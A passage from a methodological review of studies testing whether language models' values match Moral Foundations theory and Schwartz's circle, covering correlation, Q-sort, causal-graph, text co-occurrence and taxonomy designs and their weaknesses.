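*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) tested the relations between foundations directly. Kirgis had 21 models rate the severity of 116 moral violations, averaged the ratings by foundation and correlated the averages. Loyalty, authority and sanctity were strongly related to one another, as the theory predicts. Care was not strongly related to fairness, but it was to both authority and sanctity. Kirgis suggests that companies' efforts to prevent toxic output may explain the links with care.

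The result supports half of the theory's grouping, but the evidence is limited. The models come from only six companies, and models from the same company tended to give similar ratings, so there are fewer than 21 independent observations. Averaging by foundation also assumes that the foundations are valid and tests only how they relate to each other.

Simulated populations give the closest match to Schwartz's circle. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) prompted models with values to create artificial respondents, then gave them a Schwartz questionnaire. Correlations between the values closely followed human ones in every model, and the values formed roughly the predicted circle. The match was even closer when the researchers based the mix of respondents on human data.

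That last improvement comes partly from the human data itself, because a population built from human profiles already contains the human links between values. The populations built without human data are more informative, because the model had to infer how someone who prioritizes one value would feel about the others. It could have inferred this from ordinary knowledge of people or from descriptions of Schwartz's theory in its training text.

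### Sorting 140 statements

Respondents to a questionnaire can agree with every statement. To prevent this, *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses a Q-sort, in which respondents place statements in columns from lowest to highest priority and each column has a fixed number of places. The 140 statements go into nine columns of 8, 12, 16, 20, 28, 20, 16, 12 and 8. Everyone's ratings then have the same average and spread, so a general habit of agreeing doesn't affect them.

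Q methodology also differs from ordinary factor analysis in that it groups people who rank the statements alike, rather than grouping related statements. Each factor is therefore a viewpoint that several people share.

Thirty-five people living in 22 countries completed the sort, and the researchers found three viewpoints. After experts examined the statements ranked highest and lowest in each viewpoint, the researchers named the three Empathic Protection (22 people), Civic Decency (8) and Liberty & Accountability (5). The viewpoints barely changed when the researchers left out any one person.

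Each statement has one of the 19 values in Schwartz's theory as its main label. The viewpoints' names suggest that the first favours benevolence and universalism and the third favours self-direction. Each viewpoint is a ranking of statements about all 19 values, so finding three viewpoints does not mean that there are only three values. To test Schwartz's circle of values, a researcher could average the ranks of each value's statements within a viewpoint. The theory predicts that these averages fall step by step from the favoured value to the one opposite it on the circle.

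The researchers then had 12 models rank the same statements, ten times at each of two randomness settings, and a program sorted the rankings into the nine columns. To compare structures, they gave every statement a position in three dimensions. The coordinates were the statement's places in the three viewpoints for people, and came from a principal component analysis of its ten rankings for a model.

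Agreement after the best rotation ranged from 0.04 to 0.37. Two unrelated arrangements would score about 0.1, because the best rotation always produces some overlap. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models differ widely in how well they match the human structure.

However, the two sets of coordinates measure different things. The human coordinates describe how viewpoints differ. Principal component analysis first subtracts each statement's average rank, so a model's coordinates describe only how its rankings vary between attempts, not what it consistently ranks highest. Two Qwen models returned the same ranking every time and so received no score, as would a model that reproduced a human viewpoint perfectly ten times.

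A simpler comparison avoids this problem. Zheng and colleagues correlated each model's average ranking with the human viewpoints and kept the best match. Across models, the median best match was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33. These low correlations suggest a real difference between models and people, but they may reflect the task more than the models' values. When the researchers reworded the prompt for GPT-5.1, its new average ranking correlated with its old one at only 0.10 or 0.30, depending on the setting. A model whose ranking changes this much with the wording could hardly agree closely with any human viewpoint.

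A better-matched design would treat the average ranking from each of the 12 models as one participant's response and look for shared viewpoints among them. Personas could provide a larger sample.

### Graphs of which values affect which

In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) concluded that values in two small models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT, are structured very differently from human values. They measured 17 values, including resilience, uncertainty avoidance and breadth of interest, in 101 role settings. In each role they also amplified 25 features of the model's internal activity, one at a time, which gave 2,525 value profiles per model.

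They then used the Peter-Clark algorithm to infer which values influence which. The algorithm starts with a link between every pair of values. It removes a link if the two values are statistically independent after controlling for some of the others, then uses the pattern of remaining links to infer the direction of some of them.

The human side of the comparison is a reference graph that Kang and colleagues had GPT-4o draw, guided by Schwartz's theory. It contains no answers from people. Schwartz's theory describes which values are compatible, not which cause which, and most of the 17 values are not on his list, so GPT-4o had to invent much of the graph.

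To compare the graphs, the researchers changed one value by giving the model a new role or amplifying a feature, then recorded which other values changed. If a graph is good, more changes should occur among the values downstream of the altered one than among the rest.

| Model and method | Learned graph: downstream | Learned graph: others | Reference graph: downstream | Reference graph: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
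| Gemma, roles | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Gemma, features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Llama, roles | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Llama, features | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The learned graphs have some power to predict which values change for new roles and questions, though about half of the values they marked as unaffected changed too. In the reference graph, downstream values changed less often than the others in every row, so it predicted changes worse than an uninformative graph would. The most likely reason is that GPT-4o drew a poor graph for these models. The result doesn't show that the models differ from people, which would require a graph inferred from people's answers to the same questions.

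### Values that occur together in text

Researchers can also examine which values appear together in text, without asking the model to answer a questionnaire. In *What does ChatGPT return about human values?*, Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl (2023) gave GPT-3.5 the instruction "Elaborate on:" followed by an item from a Schwartz questionnaire, the definition of a value or just its name. Using a dictionary that lists words for each of the ten values, they counted how often each value's words appeared in the responses and correlated the counts.

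Multidimensional scaling turned the correlations into a map that placed values close together if their words tended to appear in the same responses. The researchers rotated this map to fit Schwartz's circle as closely as possible. A fit score above 0.85 usually counts as a match.

| Prompts | Whole map | First dimension | Second dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire items | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
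| Definitions | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Value names | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.53 |

The whole map scores higher than either dimension alone, which is possible only if the whole-map score compares the distances between values instead of their coordinates. Because distances are never negative, any two maps look similar on such a score. By a rough calculation, two unrelated maps of ten values would score between 0.83 and 0.89. The scores for the separate dimensions are more informative. A circle needs two dimensions, and only the first came close to the theory. Universalism, for instance, ended up near conformity and security instead of opposite power, perhaps because all three involve society and other people.

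The theory shaped both the prompts and the dictionary, so even the partial match is weak evidence for the theory. But the prompts' wording alone does not explain the match, because the structure did not appear when Fischer and colleagues applied the dictionary to the questionnaire items themselves.

*Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) analysed messages people wrote to one another. Eighteen participants contributed 79 chat histories, which the researchers split into conversations wherever nobody wrote for two hours. A language model, Gemma 3, rated how strongly the participant expressed each of the ten values in each conversation, or marked that there was no evidence of it.

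Correlations between values averaged 0.26 for neighbours on the circle and fell steadily with distance, to −0.17 for opposing values. Across individual pairs, the correlation between two values itself correlated at −0.54 with their distance on the circle, so the circle explains only part of the pattern.

This study has an advantage over most surveys because the researchers adjusted each participant's ratings before combining them. The correlations therefore describe changes between conversations within a person's life, which are closer to Schwartz's account of conflicting motives than differences between people are.

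The weakness is in Gemma's ratings. Its instructions described it as a specialist in Schwartz's theory, and it rated all ten values together, so it may have lowered its rating for conformity because it had just given a high one for stimulation. To protect privacy, Koo and colleagues did not have people label the conversations, but they asked participants beforehand how they differed between relationships. Excluding neutral answers, participants agreed with the direction of the system's differences 71% of the time. This supports the ratings of individual values, but Gemma could get those broadly right and still add the opposition between values itself.

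Researchers could test whether Gemma's knowledge of Schwartz's circle explains the correlations by having it rate each value in a separate request, using a plain definition without Schwartz's name. If the correlations stayed the same, that explanation would be less likely. Researchers could also describe a scrambled circle to Gemma and see whether its ratings followed that instead.

### Lists built from the data

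The designs described so far start with a list of values that psychologists wrote. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, instead drew their list from conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that a model judged to require interpretation rather than mainly facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then gave short labels, such as "patient autonomy" or "historical accuracy", to the values the assistant expressed in each conversation, which produced 3,307 distinct labels.

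The researchers converted the labels into embeddings and grouped them with K-means, the clustering algorithm that Park and colleagues also used. They formed 266 small clusters, then grouped these into 26 larger ones and finally into five. A model named and described the clusters, and people edited the results. The five top-level clusters are practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge and truth), social, protective and personal values.

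More than half of the values that Claude expressed were practical or epistemic, and the most common labels were helpfulness, professionalism and transparency, none of which is among the five moral foundations. This is partly because Huang and colleagues count as a value any consideration about what is good or desirable that guides a response. Thoroughness qualifies, although few people would call it a guiding principle in their lives. The assistant's work also matters, since people mostly do not bring it problems that involve betrayal or blasphemy.

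Human reviewers judged that the extracted labels represented the conversations accurately 98.8% of the time. This supports the labels but not their grouping. K-means returns as many clusters as a researcher requests, so the number five is not a finding about values. The algorithm also groups labels by meaning, not by whether Claude expressed them in the same conversations. "Team autonomy" and "learner autonomy" may be close because they share a word.

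Huang and colleagues report that every value on Schwartz's list seems to have an equivalent in their taxonomy. For stimulation, they suggest "intellectual curiosity and exploration" and "playfulness and humor". Equivalents are easy to find among 3,307 labels, and an unrelated list of virtues might pass the same test. The taxonomy also doesn't show which values conflict.

A researcher could use the conversations themselves to test whether Schwartz's circle emerges from labels that nobody wrote to fit it. Claude expressed an average of four values per conversation, so the researcher could count how often each pair of labels appears together. Independent raters could then match the labels to Schwartz's values without seeing the counts. The labels would reproduce the circle if neighbouring values appeared together most often and opposing values least often.

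The lexical approach in psychology already uses this kind of covariation. It assumes that people develop words for the differences that matter to them. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual steps: collect value words from dictionaries, remove synonyms and obscure terms, have people rate themselves or others on the remaining words, and look for factors in the ratings. The paper uses language models to do much of this work and derives a five-factor value system for models.

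One of the five, risk-taking, correlates at −0.78 with Schwartz's security. This fits the circle, where stimulation and security are on opposite sides. But risk and safety are nearly opposites in ordinary language, so most theories of values would predict the same result. A less obvious pair, such as achievement and benevolence, would be a better test.

The lexical method lets the number of factors depend on the data, but the choice of words still affects the result. If the researchers keep 20 words about honesty and two about pleasure, honesty is much more likely to form a factor. Removing synonyms limits this problem, but deciding whether "loyal" and "obedient" are synonyms affects whether loyalty and authority can appear as separate factors. If a model collects or filters the words, text about existing value theories in its training data may influence the selection.

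### Where the structures agree

The recovered structures are hard to compare by number because two factors across models, three viewpoints across people and five clusters of labels are counts of different things. Comparing the relations each theory predicts is more useful.

| Predicted relation | Result in these designs | Main alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Binding foundations go together | Yes, across 21 models | Similar training within companies |
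| Care goes with fairness | No, across the same models | Training against toxic output |
| Similarity falls with distance round the circle | Yes, in private chats | An annotator instructed in the theory |
| Values form a two-dimensional circle | Yes, in simulated populations; only one dimension in GPT-3.5's text | Values supplied in the prompts |
| Risk conflicts with security | Yes, in the lexical study | The ordinary meanings of the words |

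None of these studies recovered the five foundations as separate factors, and few could have. The closest attempt had complete answers from only 34 models. A fairer test would give the revised questionnaire to hundreds of personas whose descriptions don't mention the foundations, with all 36 questions asked in one session and in random order.

Schwartz's theory does better, mainly on its broad contrasts. The closest matches to the circle come from designs that gave a model some of the theory, either by assigning values to simulated people or by telling the annotator whose theory to use. The groups formed from the labels on Claude's conversations, where the researchers supplied the least, look least like either theory. The theories may have imposed their structure on the other studies' results, or an assistant's working conversations may be a poor place to look for human values. Running the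 Claude extraction on the private chats would help separate these explanations, because the same people's messages would then have both theory-based ratings and freely chosen labels.
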